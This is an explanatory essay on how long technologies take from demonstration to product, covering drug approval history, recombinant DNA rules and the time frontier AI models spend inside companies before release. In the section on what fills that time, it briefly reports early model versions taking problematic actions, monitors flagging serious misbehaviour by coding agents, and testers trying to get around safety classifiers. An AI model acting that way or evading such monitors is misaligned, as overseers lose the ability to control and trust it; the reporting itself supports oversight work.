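Authorization also came quickly because it required less evidence than full approval. The FDA asked for a median of two months of observation after the second dose before considering emergency authorization. It gave the Pfizer vaccine full approval, based on longer observation, in August 2021, nineteen months after the virus's sequence was published. *Factors associated with acceleration of clinical development for infectious diseases*, a study of medicines in the European Union, puts this vaccine's clinical development at eight months, compared with a median of 7.3 years for the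 field.

### Insulin, before the law required proof

In the summer of 1921, Frederick Banting and Charles Best at the University of Toronto lowered the blood sugar of diabetic dogs with an extract of pancreas. Doctors first injected a patient, 14-year-old Leonard Thompson, on January 11, 1922. That extract did little and irritated the skin, but a purer batch twelve days later brought his blood sugar down. The drug company Eli Lilly joined the work in May 1922, learned to make insulin in large quantities from the pancreases of slaughtered animals, and put it on sale in the United States in October 1923, about two years after the dog experiments.

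American law at the time did not require companies to prove anything before selling a medicine. But insulin would have been approved relatively quickly under modern rules too. Its effect appeared within hours, and most of the first patients would otherwise have died, so doctors needed only a few cases to see that it worked. Proof takes years when a drug's benefit is small, slow to appear, or limited to some patients.

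Congress required proof of safety in 1938, after a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed about 100 people. It added proof of effectiveness in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe.

### Does the delay cost lives?

Critics of these laws argue that patients die while waiting for drugs that already work. If a drug prevents 10,000 deaths a year, each year of delay results in 10,000 preventable deaths. Regulators have a reason to be too cautious, because the victims of a bad drug are easy to identify, while nobody can name the people an earlier approval would have saved. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that the 1962 law had more than halved the number of new drugs introduced each year and done little to improve their quality.

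Delay is expensive. Morris and colleagues cite a study of British heart disease research in which the health benefits alone returned 9% a year on the money invested, assuming a lag of 17 years. A lag of 10 years would raise the return to 13%, and 25 years would lower it to 6%. Drug companies have paid $100 million or more for a voucher that shortens the FDA's review by four months, according to Brown and colleagues.

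Defenders of required trials reply that nobody knows in advance which drugs work. In the figures from DiMasi's group, about 21 of every 100 drugs that enter human trials reach phase 3, and 12 win approval. Selling drugs after phase 2 would have given patients those 12 years earlier, but also 9 that failed, and doctors couldn't have told them apart. Some of the 9 failed for commercial reasons, so not all were useless or harmful. But without trials, bad treatments can stay in use for a long time. According to Morris and colleagues, doctors routinely gave lidocaine for 25 years to prevent complications after heart attacks, with no evidence that it worked.

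Advocates for the FDA also deny that it is slow. The research and advocacy group Friends of Cancer Research reports in *20 Years of FDA Leadership in Novel Cancer Drug Approvals* (2025) that the agency approved 143 of 152 cancer drugs before its European counterpart. This counters the claim that Americans wait longer than Europeans, but both agencies could still be too slow.

The critics have the better case on drugs for fatal diseases with no other treatment, and regulators have partly accepted it. During the AIDS epidemic, under pressure from patients, the FDA let companies apply for approval without completing large trials, and HIV drugs had the shortest development times of any kind of drug, according to Hanney and colleagues. For most other drugs, the defenders are right that phase 3 is worth its time. It would be better to shorten the waiting around it, as vaccine makers did in 2020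 while still running large trials. IQVIA reports that recruiting patients for a trial took 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9 the year before.

### Recombinant DNA: rules made during the lag

A long lag also gives people time to agree on rules before a product exists. In 1973 Stanley Cohen at Stanford University, Herbert Boyer at the University of California, San Francisco, and their colleagues cut and joined pieces of DNA to make what scientists call recombinant DNA, and got bacteria to copy it. Boyer described the work at a conference that June, and some of the audience worried that a bacterium carrying the wrong gene could escape and spread disease. The chairs of the conference wrote to the National Academy of Sciences, and the journal *Science* printed their letter in September, before Cohen and Boyer's own paper came out.

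In July 1974 eleven scientists led by Paul Berg, including Cohen and Boyer, used a second letter in *Science* to ask researchers everywhere to stop two kinds of experiment until they understood the risks better. One was giving bacteria genes for toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and the other was inserting DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer. The request had no legal force, but scientists appear to have followed it.

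About 150 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California in February 1975. They agreed to let most experiments resume, with precautions that depended on the estimated risk. Low-risk work could go on in an ordinary laboratory, while riskier work needed sealed facilities and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. They agreed not to do the most dangerous experiments. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these principles into guidelines and made them a condition of its grants.

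Two years later, scientists at the California company Genentech and at City of Hope, a research hospital near Los Angeles, got bacteria to produce human insulin. Eli Lilly developed it into a medicine, and the FDA approved it in October 1982 after a review of about five months. Approval came nine years after the 1973 experiment and four years after bacteria first made human insulin. The guidelines came about three years after the experiment and six years before the approval.

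Several things besides the long lag made this possible. The researchers discussed their work openly before they had anything to sell, few laboratories could do the experiments, and most depended on public grants that the NIH could withhold. The people who wrote the first rules were mainly the scientists doing the work, and people outside science had little say at Asilomar. The public became involved in 1976, when the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at the city's universities. A panel of residents studied the question for several months and recommended letting the work go ahead with extra safeguards, which the city then wrote into law.

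The feared epidemics never happened, and the NIH began relaxing its rules in 1978. James Watson, one of the eleven signers of the 1974 letter, came to regard the moratorium as a mistake. It did little harm, since it lasted seven months and no patient was waiting for a finished product. The guidelines did not bind companies that took no federal money, but Genentech and Lilly followed them voluntarily.

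## From AI research result to AI product

The fair way to compare AI with the battery, the copier and the transistor is to measure the time from the paper that first showed a technique working to the first product that depends on it. These dates are well documented for four techniques behind the chatbots, image generators and coding assistants of 2022.

### Four techniques and their products

**The transformer** is the type of neural network used in most language models. It relates all the words in a sentence to each other at once, instead of reading them one at a time, so many processors can share the work. In June 2017, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues showed in *Attention Is All You Need* that a transformer could translate English into German better than any earlier system, after much less training.

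A team made up mostly of Google researchers introduced the transformer in June 2017 in *Attention Is All You Need*. Google built a transformer called BERT in 2018 and added it to its search engine on October 25, 2019, two years and four months after the paper (Abril 2019, *Google Says Its Latest Tech Tweak Provides Better Search Results. Here's How*). According to Google's *Understanding searches better than ever before*, BERT would improve about one in ten American searches in English. Some of the BERT models were too demanding for ordinary hardware, so Google began using its newest AI chips to serve search results.

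Search is free to use, so this was not a first sale. In June 2020 OpenAI launched an API, an interface through which other companies' software could send text to its transformer GPT-3 and get text back (OpenAI, 2020). OpenAI later called the API its first commercial product. The lag from paper to first sale was therefore three years, unless someone sold a smaller product containing a transformer sooner. ChatGPT launched at the end of November 2022, almost five and a half years after the paper (The Decoder, *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*).

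**Training from human preferences** also dates from June 2017. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had people compare pairs of short clips of a program's behavior and pick the better one. The program learned from these choices to play Atari games and control simulated robots, and about an hour of human time was enough to teach it a new behavior.

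OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes how the company applied the method to GPT-3. People wrote example answers to customers' prompts and ranked several of the model's own answers. OpenAI trained a second model to predict the rankings, then used its predictions as the score in reinforcement learning to produce InstructGPT. People preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

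API customers could use an early InstructGPT from January 2021, three years and seven months after the Atari paper, and InstructGPT became the API's default a year later. ChatGPT followed, trained with the same methods, according to OpenAI (2022). It was free at first, and in February 2023 OpenAI added a $20-a-month subscription alongside the free version (*Introducing ChatGPT Plus*, 2023).

Most of the delay before InstructGPT probably came from the lack of a language model good enough to be worth correcting. OpenAI released the early version only seven months after it opened the API, and the extra training took less than 2% of the computing used to pretrain GPT-3. The mouse was similarly delayed by the lack of a computer that people wanted to use it with. OpenAI then used the product to improve the technique, training the 2022 version on prompts that people had typed into the 2021 one.

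**Diffusion models** make images by removing noise. During training, a program adds noise to pictures in small steps until nothing recognizable is left, and the network learns to undo each step. It can then start from pure noise and turn it into a new picture. Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues published the idea, with working code, in *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* in March 2015.

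The pictures were poor for the next five years. In *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (June 2020), Ho, Jain and Abbeel got image quality similar to that of a leading rival method. *Semantic Image Synthesis via Diffusion Models* (2022) credits them with the first high-quality results from this kind of model. Speed was the next obstacle, because the network has to run many times for each image. *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2021) cut the number of runs about tenfold with almost no loss of quality, which is important for practical use, according to its abstract.

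OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) announced the first paid version of its image generator on July 20, 2022, at $15 for 115 credits. The timeline in OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) puts this in June, but the dated announcement is the better source. The paid version came seven years and four months after the 2015 paper, and two years and one month after the 2020 one.

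**Code models** are language models trained on large amounts of computer code. On June 29, 2021, GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, opened a limited preview of Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types (GitHub, 2021). Copilot ran on a version of OpenAI's Codex model. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) described Codex the following month. GitHub put Copilot on general sale at $10 a month on June 21, 2022 (GitHub, 2022).

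Copilot's lag is about a year if counted from the preview. The paper is a bad starting point because GitHub and OpenAI had already been building Copilot for a year, and hundreds of developers were using it internally every day, according to Visual Studio Magazine (2021). The lag could be close to two years if counted from the first working internal version, whose date is not public.

The table compares these cases with four from computing and printing.

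| Technology | Demonstration | First sale | Lag | Main wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code models | Copilot preview, June 2021 | Copilot, June 2022 | 1 year | Trial with users |
| Transformer | June 2017 | OpenAI API, June 2020 | 3 years | Larger models, chips to run them |
| Training from human preferences | June 2017 | InstructGPT, January 2021 | 3 years 7 months | A good enough language model |
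| Diffusion, from the idea | March 2015 | DALL·E, July 2022 | 7 years 4 months | Image quality |
| Diffusion, from good images | June 2020 | DALL·E, July 2022 | 2 years 1 month | Speed, control by text |
| Relational database | 1974 | Honeywell, 1976 | 2 years | A company to sell it |
| Laser printer | 1971 | Xerox 9700, 1977 | 6 years | Cheaper parts, Xerox's backing |
| Xerography | 1938 | Model A, 1949 | 11 years | A backer, better materials |
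| Mouse | about 1965 | PARC version, late 1970s | 12 to 14 years | A computer to attach it to |

AI techniques reached the market much faster than the copier or the mouse. But the relational database, which also needed no new hardware, took only two years in the 1970s, so most of AI's advantage in this table may come from being software.

These techniques also had a long history. Roboticist Rodney Brooks's *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* traces today's language models back to a mathematical model of neurons published in 1943, and counts about sixty years of research before the field took off. In his account, a new idea takes ten to twenty years to become a solid laboratory technology, followed by a rush in which major variations appear every six months or so. The four techniques date from that rush, so they are more like new generations of chips than like the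 first transistor.

### Why software gets to market quickly

The research version of an AI model and the product can be almost the same file. In August 2022 Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, an image generator that fits in a few gigabytes. According to the company's *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, the public version had only a little more training than the one researchers already had, and its license allowed commercial use. Willison (2022), in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, notes that anyone with a powerful enough graphics card could run it at home. By comparison, Haloid spent ten years getting from a hand-operated copier to an automatic one. Some AI models do need changes before they go on sale. For example, the version of Codex in Copilot was different from the one in the paper.

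AI products can often reach users through software they already use. Google could add BERT to its existing search engine, and GitHub released Copilot as an extension to a popular code editor. Neither company had to build a factory or find shops to sell its product.

A general model also doesn't need a particular use in advance. OpenAI offered GPT-3 for almost any task involving English text and left its customers to find the applications. Nine months later there were more than 300, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021). Narrower software can take much longer to become a product. Microsoft (2018) describes a feature of its assistant Cortana that picked out commitments people had made in their messages. More than ten years before the product team started, company researchers had shown that machine learning could do this. The team still had to work out who wanted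 the feature and adapt the research.

Users will also pay for software that is often wrong if they can easily catch its mistakes. In tests by Chen and colleagues, Codex solved 28.8% of programming problems on its first attempt. That failure rate would be unacceptable in a pacemaker, but a programmer can delete a bad suggestion in a second.

Chatbot mistakes are harder to spot. OpenAI launched ChatGPT with a warning that it sometimes wrote plausible but incorrect answers, and no regulator had to approve it first. DeepMind had trained a similar chatbot, Sparrow, with human feedback, but held it back for security reasons, according to The Decoder. When a chatbot was released therefore depended largely on how much risk the company would accept.

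### Are the famous cases typical?

All four techniques led to well-known products, so they have the same selection bias as Enos's list. A much larger sample gives longer times. *Measuring how computer science research translates into innovation and development* (Cinus, Septiandri and colleagues, 2025) covers 200,000 computing papers from 1980 to 2022 and uses survival analysis to correct for their different ages. Ideas in computer vision and language processing took about 5 years to get into shared collections of code. Patents took 10 to 15 years. Only 11.6% of the papers had reached a code collection and 7.1% a patent. Code collections and patents are not products, but the longer times suggest that the famous techniques moved faster than usual.

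*Breaking Out of the Ivory Tower* (2023) looked at patents that cite research on how people interact with computers, and found that the cited papers were 10.5 years old on average. The median age rose from about 5 years in 1989 to between 10 and 15 in 2014, but much of that rise could be an artifact of the sample. Its papers start in 1980, so a 1989 patent's citations to papers more than nine years old are left out. Long lags are therefore missing from the early years, whereas right truncation removes them from the recent ones.

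### Products that have to work in the physical world

Driverless cars took much longer. Brooks remembers a 1987 talk about a car that drove itself on a freeway near Munich. DARPA held a race for driverless vehicles through the desert in 2005 and another on city-style streets in 2007. Brooks says the public began to believe in the idea with the second race. Waymo, which began as a Google project, started charging passengers in the suburbs of Phoenix in December 2018, with an employee at the wheel. It began offering the public rides there with nobody at the wheel in October 2020.

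| Start event | Years to paid rides, 2018 | Years to public rides with no driver, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Munich freeway car, 1987 | 31 | 33 |
| Desert race, 2005 | 13 | 15 |
| City race, 2007 | 11 | 13 |

Copying the driving software costs nothing, but a company can't sell a ride until it is confident that the car will handle rare, dangerous situations. A simple calculation shows how slowly that confidence builds. If cars cause deaths at a constant rate of *r* per mile, the chance of driving *N* miles without one is exp(−*r* × *N*). To be 95% confident that its cars are no deadlier than human drivers, a company that has had no deaths needs

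N = 3 ÷ r

because exp(−3) is about 5%. Human drivers in the United States have roughly one fatal accident per 100 million miles, so the company would need about 300 million miles. A hundred test cars, each driving 100,000 miles a year, would take thirty years. Companies can learn sooner from simulations and from minor crashes, which are more common, but neither is direct evidence about deaths.

AI that reads mammograms faces a similar problem, although it is only software. Companies were already selling it when a Swedish randomized trial began in 2021, so the wait for proof delayed wider use rather than the first sale. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026 as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* About 106,000 women took part. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening,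 compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, with no increase in false alarms.

The slowest part was counting the cancers that doctors diagnosed between one screening and the next, some of which the screening had missed. Researchers can only wait for these to appear. The AI group had 12% fewer, but the difference was not statistically significant. If about 2 women in 1,000 develop such a cancer, each half of the trial would have only about a hundred cases, and chance could easily produce a 12% gap.

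Weather forecasters adopted AI quickly because they can soon check whether a forecast was right. In 2025 the US National Hurricane Center began working with Google DeepMind on forecasting storms with AI. Within about five days of a forecast, the center knows where the storm went, so a single hurricane season provides many forecasts to score. Forecasters can also run a new model alongside the old ones and ignore it when they distrust it, unlike passengers in a driverless car.

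In these cases the time needed for proof depends mostly on how soon a mistake shows up.

| Product | A serious mistake | When it shows up |
|---|---|---|
| Code suggestion | The program fails | Often within minutes |
| Hurricane forecast | The storm goes somewhere else | Within about five days |
| Mammogram reading | A missed cancer | Up to about two years later |
| Driverless car | A fatal crash | After many millions of miles |

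### On sale but not yet in use

Brooks objects that people confuse a product's arrival with its adoption. Software costs nothing to copy, he argues, yet it typically takes 20 years or more to spread because businesses don't want to reorganize their work around it. Bell Labs began developing the Unix operating system in 1969, for example, and commercial versions were shipping about 15 years later. He doesn't think AI will be an exception.

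The early evidence is mixed. According to GitHub, more than 1.2 million developers used Copilot's preview in its first year. Software can therefore find its first users quickly, though trying a tool is easier than reorganizing a business around it. Driverless cars are spreading more slowly. Brooks reports that Waymo is licensed to operate about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, a tiny fraction of the city's cars.

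Brooks's objection matters most for forecasts of jobs and economic growth. It matters less for safety, because a dangerous model doesn't need wide adoption to cause harm. A single customer could misuse it on the day it is released, and outside testing after that would be too late to prevent the misuse.

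## How long finished AI models stay inside the company

The internal-to-public lag is the time between a model's wide use inside the company and its general release. The time available for outside testing before release depends on this lag. Anthropic published the date when Claude Mythos Preview went into wide internal use. For most other models, outsiders have to rely on remarks, leaks and press reports, which give the dates of different events.

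### Claude Mythos Preview and Fable 5

Anthropic's staff got an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the test report published with the model. On April 7, 42 days later, Anthropic gave access to a small number of partner organizations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity use only. The company decided against a general release, largely because the model could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and exploit them on its own.

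On June 9 the company released a related model, Fable 5, to everyone (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). The public thus got abilities of that kind 105 days after the staff began using Mythos Preview and 63 days after the partners did. Fable 5 itself is a later model and probably spent less time inside the company. By comparison, PARC's staff used their laser printer for about four years before Xerox sold one.

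Anthropic employees were already using Mythos Preview heavily during the 42 days. In a March survey of 130 employees, the median estimate was that the model multiplied their output by four, according to The Decoder, although Anthropic thinks the real figure is slightly lower. Outsiders knew little about the model. Fortune revealed its existence in March after a data leak, and Anthropic published its test results on April 7.

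### Models with less certain dates

OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it in March 2023, according to *How useful is the information you get*, an essay by Buck and Anders from the AI safety organization Redwood Research. Those seven months include the training that follows pretraining, so this count starts earlier than the one for Mythos Preview.

The same essay gives ten months for o1, an OpenAI model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. An early form called Q* existed by November 2023, and OpenAI released o1 in September 2024. But Q* was a research result, and o1 was the product developed from it. The ten months are therefore more like the three years from the transformer paper to the first paid product than like the time a finished model is held before release.

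Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had been trained nine to twelve months earlier, between late January and late April 2024. Anthropic released the model that June, so the lag would be two to five months. If Amodei meant the upgraded version that Anthropic released under the same name in October 2024, the lag would be six to nine months. He also did not specify whether "training" meant only pretraining.

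In July 2025 an unreleased OpenAI model reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. GPT-5, which OpenAI launched in early August, was a different model. According to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a commentary from August 28, the olympiad model's release was still months away. The end of this lag is hard to date because OpenAI could put the same mathematical ability into a later model with another name. The commentary supports only a minimum lag of about a month.

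The most recent dates come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. METR saw performance data on released and unreleased models but did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased ones. It published its findings on November 5 in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

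An appendix to that assessment lists four unreleased models, according to *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Anthropic finished training one in 2022 and the other three, called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October 2026. Each model's minimum lag runs from the last day its training could have ended to November 5. Any of them may have gone on sale since then under another name.

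| Model | Start event | End event | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of pretraining, about August 2022 | Release, March 2023 | About 7 months | Buck and Anders |
| o1 | Early form existed by November 2023 | Release, September 2024 | At least 10 months | Buck and Anders |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | "Training", January to April 2024 | Release, June 2024 | 2 to 5 months | Amodei |
| OpenAI's olympiad model | Gold-medal result, July 2025 | Unreleased on August 28, 2025 | More than a month | AI Frontiers |
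| Claude Mythos Preview | Internal use, February 24, 2026 | Access for partners, April 7, 2026 | 42 days | Anthropic |
| Mythos Preview, then Fable 5 | Internal use of Mythos Preview, February 24, 2026 | General release of Fable 5, June 9, 2026 | 105 days | Anthropic, Nolan |
| Anthropic's 2022 model | End of training, 2022 | Unreleased on November 5, 2026 | At least 3 years 10 months | 新智元 |
| Model 2 | End of training, July 2026 | Unreleased on November 5, 2026 | At least 97 days | 新智元 |
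| Model 3 | End of training, August or September 2026 | Unreleased on November 5, 2026 | At least 36 days | 新智元 |
| Model 4 | End of training, September or October 2026 | Unreleased on November 5, 2026 | At least 5 days | 新智元 |

These waits are counted from different events, and the difference is large enough to change their ranking. GPT-4's seven months begin at the end of pretraining, while the 105 days for Mythos Preview and Fable 5 begin at internal use. The public's wait from the end of pretraining would also be seven months if Anthropic finished pretraining Mythos Preview in early November 2025, and five if it finished in early January 2026.

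GPT-6 Astra is not in the table because only its release date is firm. OpenAI began a phased rollout to a limited set of organizations on September 3, 2026, with paying ChatGPT users to follow over the next several days, according to *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026). The model had already helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics by then, according to OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, so people must have been working with some version of it earlier. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI also used GPT-6.2 Astra internally before its November release, but gives no start date. Claude Fable 5.2 is also left out for lack of a start date.

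### What fills the time

Some of the lag is ordinary development. Anthropic's staff received an early version of Mythos Preview in February, and the company kept training the model while they used it. Most of the tests the company reported were of the final version, so they could not begin until training ended.

Safety testing takes up another part of this time, and it now starts before internal use. Anthropic was worried enough about the abilities of Mythos Preview to hold a 24-hour review before letting staff use it widely, which it had never done before. The review was meant to make sure the model would not damage the company's own systems. Outside groups, including government organizations, later tested the model for risks such as hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control.

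Internal use also serves as a test. Anthropic found problems in its safety processes only after its staff had begun using Mythos Preview, and some early versions took actions the company describes as problematic. OpenAI tested Astra in a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also covers outside evaluations by Apollo Research and the British government's AI Security Institute.

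Anthropic waited between Mythos Preview and Fable 5 mainly because it needed classifiers, smaller programs that detect dangerous requests, for subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. When the classifiers block a response from Fable 5, the less powerful Claude Opus 4.8 usually answers instead. Anthropic had testers try to get around them before launch. Dianne Na Penn, an Anthropic head of product, told Nolan that the timing of the release was largely due to greater confidence in these protections.

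Anthropic released the model on June 9, before its filters were perfect. Penn expected them to block some harmless requests at first and said the company would keep improving them after launch, because it wanted to make the model available as soon as it safely could. In Anthropic's early data, at least 95% of sessions ran entirely on Fable 5. A company therefore has some choice about how much of this work to do before release. Postponing it is safer when filters block too much than when they block too little.

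A new model may also be too expensive to sell widely. Companies charge by the token, a short piece of text that is often a word or part of one. Fable 5 went on sale at $10 per million tokens that it reads and $50 per million that it writes, twice the price of Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's tests of Model 4, an average agentic coding task used about 10 million input tokens and 94,000 output tokens, according to 新智元. At Fable 5's prices, that task would cost

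10 × $10 + 0.094 × $50 = about $105

before any discount for text that the model reads repeatedly. At such a price, a company has good reason to make the model more efficient before it launches. OpenAI promoted GPT-6.2 in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* partly on the ground that it does better on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens.

Safety measures need computing power too. When Astra uses tools for outside customers, a monitoring system checks for misbehavior, which OpenAI says comes at "significant compute cost". The company already had a similar system for its own staff's use, but extending it to every customer takes many more chips. It is unclear how many days this adds to a release, since a company can admit customers gradually, as OpenAI did with Astra.

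The last part is preparing the launch. OpenAI updated the software around Astra at the same time as the model, and the two updates together let Astra complete computer tasks 1.9 times faster than the existing product. At least one outside company had tried Astra by launch day, since the announcement includes its praise for the model's performance in Devin, a coding agent. Companies can do this work during safety tests, much as vaccine makers built up production during their trials in 2020, so adding up the time for each task would overstate the lag.

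A company can also hold back a model that is ready to release. AI Frontiers points out that a model that speeds up research is worth more to a company if its competitors can't buy it. By August 2025, for example, Google was using an internal coding assistant trained on its own private data. In informal surveys at Anthropic, staff estimated that the models of spring 2025 made them 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast, Mythos 5 about 5 times as fast in June 2026, and Model 4 about 12 times as fast in October. These estimates are probably too high, but they suggest that the incentive to keep a model in-house is growing.

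Outsiders can also benefit from the delay before release. In 2025, AI Frontiers proposed that companies use it as an "adaptation buffer", giving security firms early access to a model so they can repair the weaknesses it finds before attackers have anything similar. Anthropic did much the same in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which gave software maintainers access to Mythos Preview. They had it for 63 days before the public got Fable 5, whose filters were designed to block the same security skills.

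### Did the lag shrink between 2023 and 2025?

Buck and Anders write that companies now release most models fairly soon after finishing training and tests, a change they attribute mainly to competition. They think OpenAI's lead has shrunk so much since ChatGPT that it probably couldn't risk holding back a leading model for seven months again.

The dates don't show a clear trend. In order of release, the lags are seven months for GPT-4, two to five for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and at least ten for o1. Without o1, whose lag is counted from a research result, the lag appears to fall, but only if Amodei was talking about the June version of Sonnet. The one case from 2025, the olympiad model, has no end date. In August 2025, AI Frontiers wrote that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spend months inside the company before release.

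The lag for leading commercial models probably got shorter. Competition gave companies a strong reason to hurry, and Buck and Anders talk to many people who work at those companies. But this is mostly a judgment by informed observers, and a difference of a few months among three models from two companies could easily be due to chance.

Frequent releases aren't evidence of a short lag either. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, but a company can work on several models at once, as chipmakers do with generations of chips. Anthropic, for example, finished training Models 2, 3 and 4 within about four months, and all three were still unreleased in early November.

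### How far ahead insiders are

Buck and Anders ask a slightly different question in their essay: how far into the future would a crystal ball have to see to be as useful to someone trying to make AI safe as a job at a leading AI company? They guess 2.5 months, and report a similar median from the company employees they asked.

This figure falls between the 42 and 105 days for Mythos Preview, but it doesn't measure how long models stay inside the company. It covers everything an employee might learn, including how a company trains its models to behave and how its managers respond to warning signs. Buck and Anders consider those two things more important than early knowledge of what a model can do. They rate secret algorithms as the least important, since models that anyone can download are not far behind and people can learn a good deal about training from them.

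An ordinary outsider is probably more than 2.5 months behind, because Buck and Anders often talk to company researchers and hear rumors from several companies. Employees don't know everything either, since they see little of what competitors are doing and their own company restricts some information to particular teams. Buck and Anders estimate that a technical employee's knowledge is closer to the chief executive's than to an outside researcher's. They say they are not very sure of the 2.5-month figure.

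Outsiders can learn about a model before they can use it. They had detailed test results for Mythos Preview after 42 days, though most of them could not use it. Buck and Anders think this partly makes up for the lack of a release. With o1, outsiders got the model and most of what they know about its training only after ten months. Companies can also keep details of a model secret after releasing it. Buck and Anders expect them to sell more finished products, such as coding agents, which reveal less about the underlying model than direct access would.

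Independent reviews take even longer to reach the public. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers its models as of July 15. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out on November 5, 113 days after that date. METR had access to non-public information while it worked on the review.

### What changed in 2026

Until 2026, a company that finished a strong model generally either released it to everyone or said little about it. Mythos Preview was the first model for which Anthropic published a system card without making the model generally available. Anthropic held it back because of the risk of hacking, although its safety policy did not require this.

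By September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were all giving their most capable versions for cybersecurity only to approved users, according to the analyst firm Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*. The versions ordinary businesses can buy are therefore deliberately a step behind, which makes it harder to give a single figure for the lag. OpenAI planned to release Astra to all its paying users within days of the first organizations getting it, but has no planned date for giving the general public its full hacking abilities.

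The delays have also become more public. Anthropic announced in advance that it would delay its latest model by six weeks. In 2023 OpenAI did not need to explain its seven-month wait to release GPT-4, because hardly anyone outside the company knew the model existed.

However, Buck and Anders expect competition to shorten the lag further in the near term, but they expect the lag to grow later if one company's models speed up its research enough to put it clearly ahead. Such a company could keep its best model to itself without losing customers to a rival. METR's findings make this more plausible. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. These figures don't show that Anthropic is holding models back because it is ahead, and its stated reasons for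 holding back Mythos Preview were about safety.

The lag between finishing a model and releasing it has become more uneven. It may still be shorter than GPT-4's seven months for everyday abilities, but companies now deliberately lengthen it for dangerous ones. With an internal start date from only one company, it is too early to give an industry-wide trend in days.

### The models that are missing

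Any table like the one above leaves out models that companies have neither released nor mentioned. In late September 2026, for example, OpenAI pulled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of security worries (Hale 2026, *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*). A list of that week's releases would have shown neither the finished model nor its delay. The problem is worse for recent models because those with long delays have not been released yet, which statisticians call right truncation.

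GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet waited an average of about five months before release. Including Anthropic's unreleased 2022 model, which has waited at least 3 years and 10 months, raises the average to at least 19 months. Neither figure is a good estimate of how long a typical model waits, because Anthropic may have no plans to release the 2022 model. As with drugs, researchers need to know whether the company has abandoned it.

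Companies also choose what to disclose. OpenAI had more reason to announce a gold medal than to mention an unreleased model with less impressive results. METR could publish only part of what it learned, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers. According to 新智元, one redacted table forecast the scores of models Anthropic expected to have in the next few months.

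Companies could give outsiders a useful estimate without describing any particular model. Little's law, a standard result about queues, gives the average wait as

average wait = number of models waiting ÷ number of models finished per month

If a company finishes one model a month and usually has three waiting, the average wait is three months. This calculation works only if the queue is roughly stable and the company removes abandoned models from the count. The average would also hide a single exceptional model that waited much longer than the rest. But a company could report every quarter how many models it finished and how many were waiting, without revealing how it trained them.

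## What a delay is worth in capability

If models improve twice as fast, people who wait the same number of days for a new one fall twice as far behind. The capability gap is the difference in measured ability between the best internal model and the best public one on the same date. It is roughly

capability gap = rate of progress × lag

This formula requires a scale of capability. Epoch AI, a research organization, combines the results of many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. Anthropic calculates its own version, AECI, which also includes its internal benchmarks, so scores on the two scales are not interchangeable.

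*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's figures, reports that the company's models gained 15.5 AECI points per year before Claude Opus 4.5 was released in November 2025 and 28.8 per year afterward. The table applies both rates to a 60-day lag and to the two lags for Mythos Preview, 42 days until partners had it and 105 days until the public got Fable 5.

| Lag | Gap at 15.5 points a year | Gap at 28.8 points a year |
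|---|---|---|
| 42 days | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| 60 days | 2.5 | 4.7 |
| 105 days | 4.5 | 8.3 |

If progress runs 1.9 times as fast, the lag has to fall to 53% of its old length (1 ÷ 1.9) to keep the capability gap constant. A company that used to wait 105 days would have to release its models after about 55.

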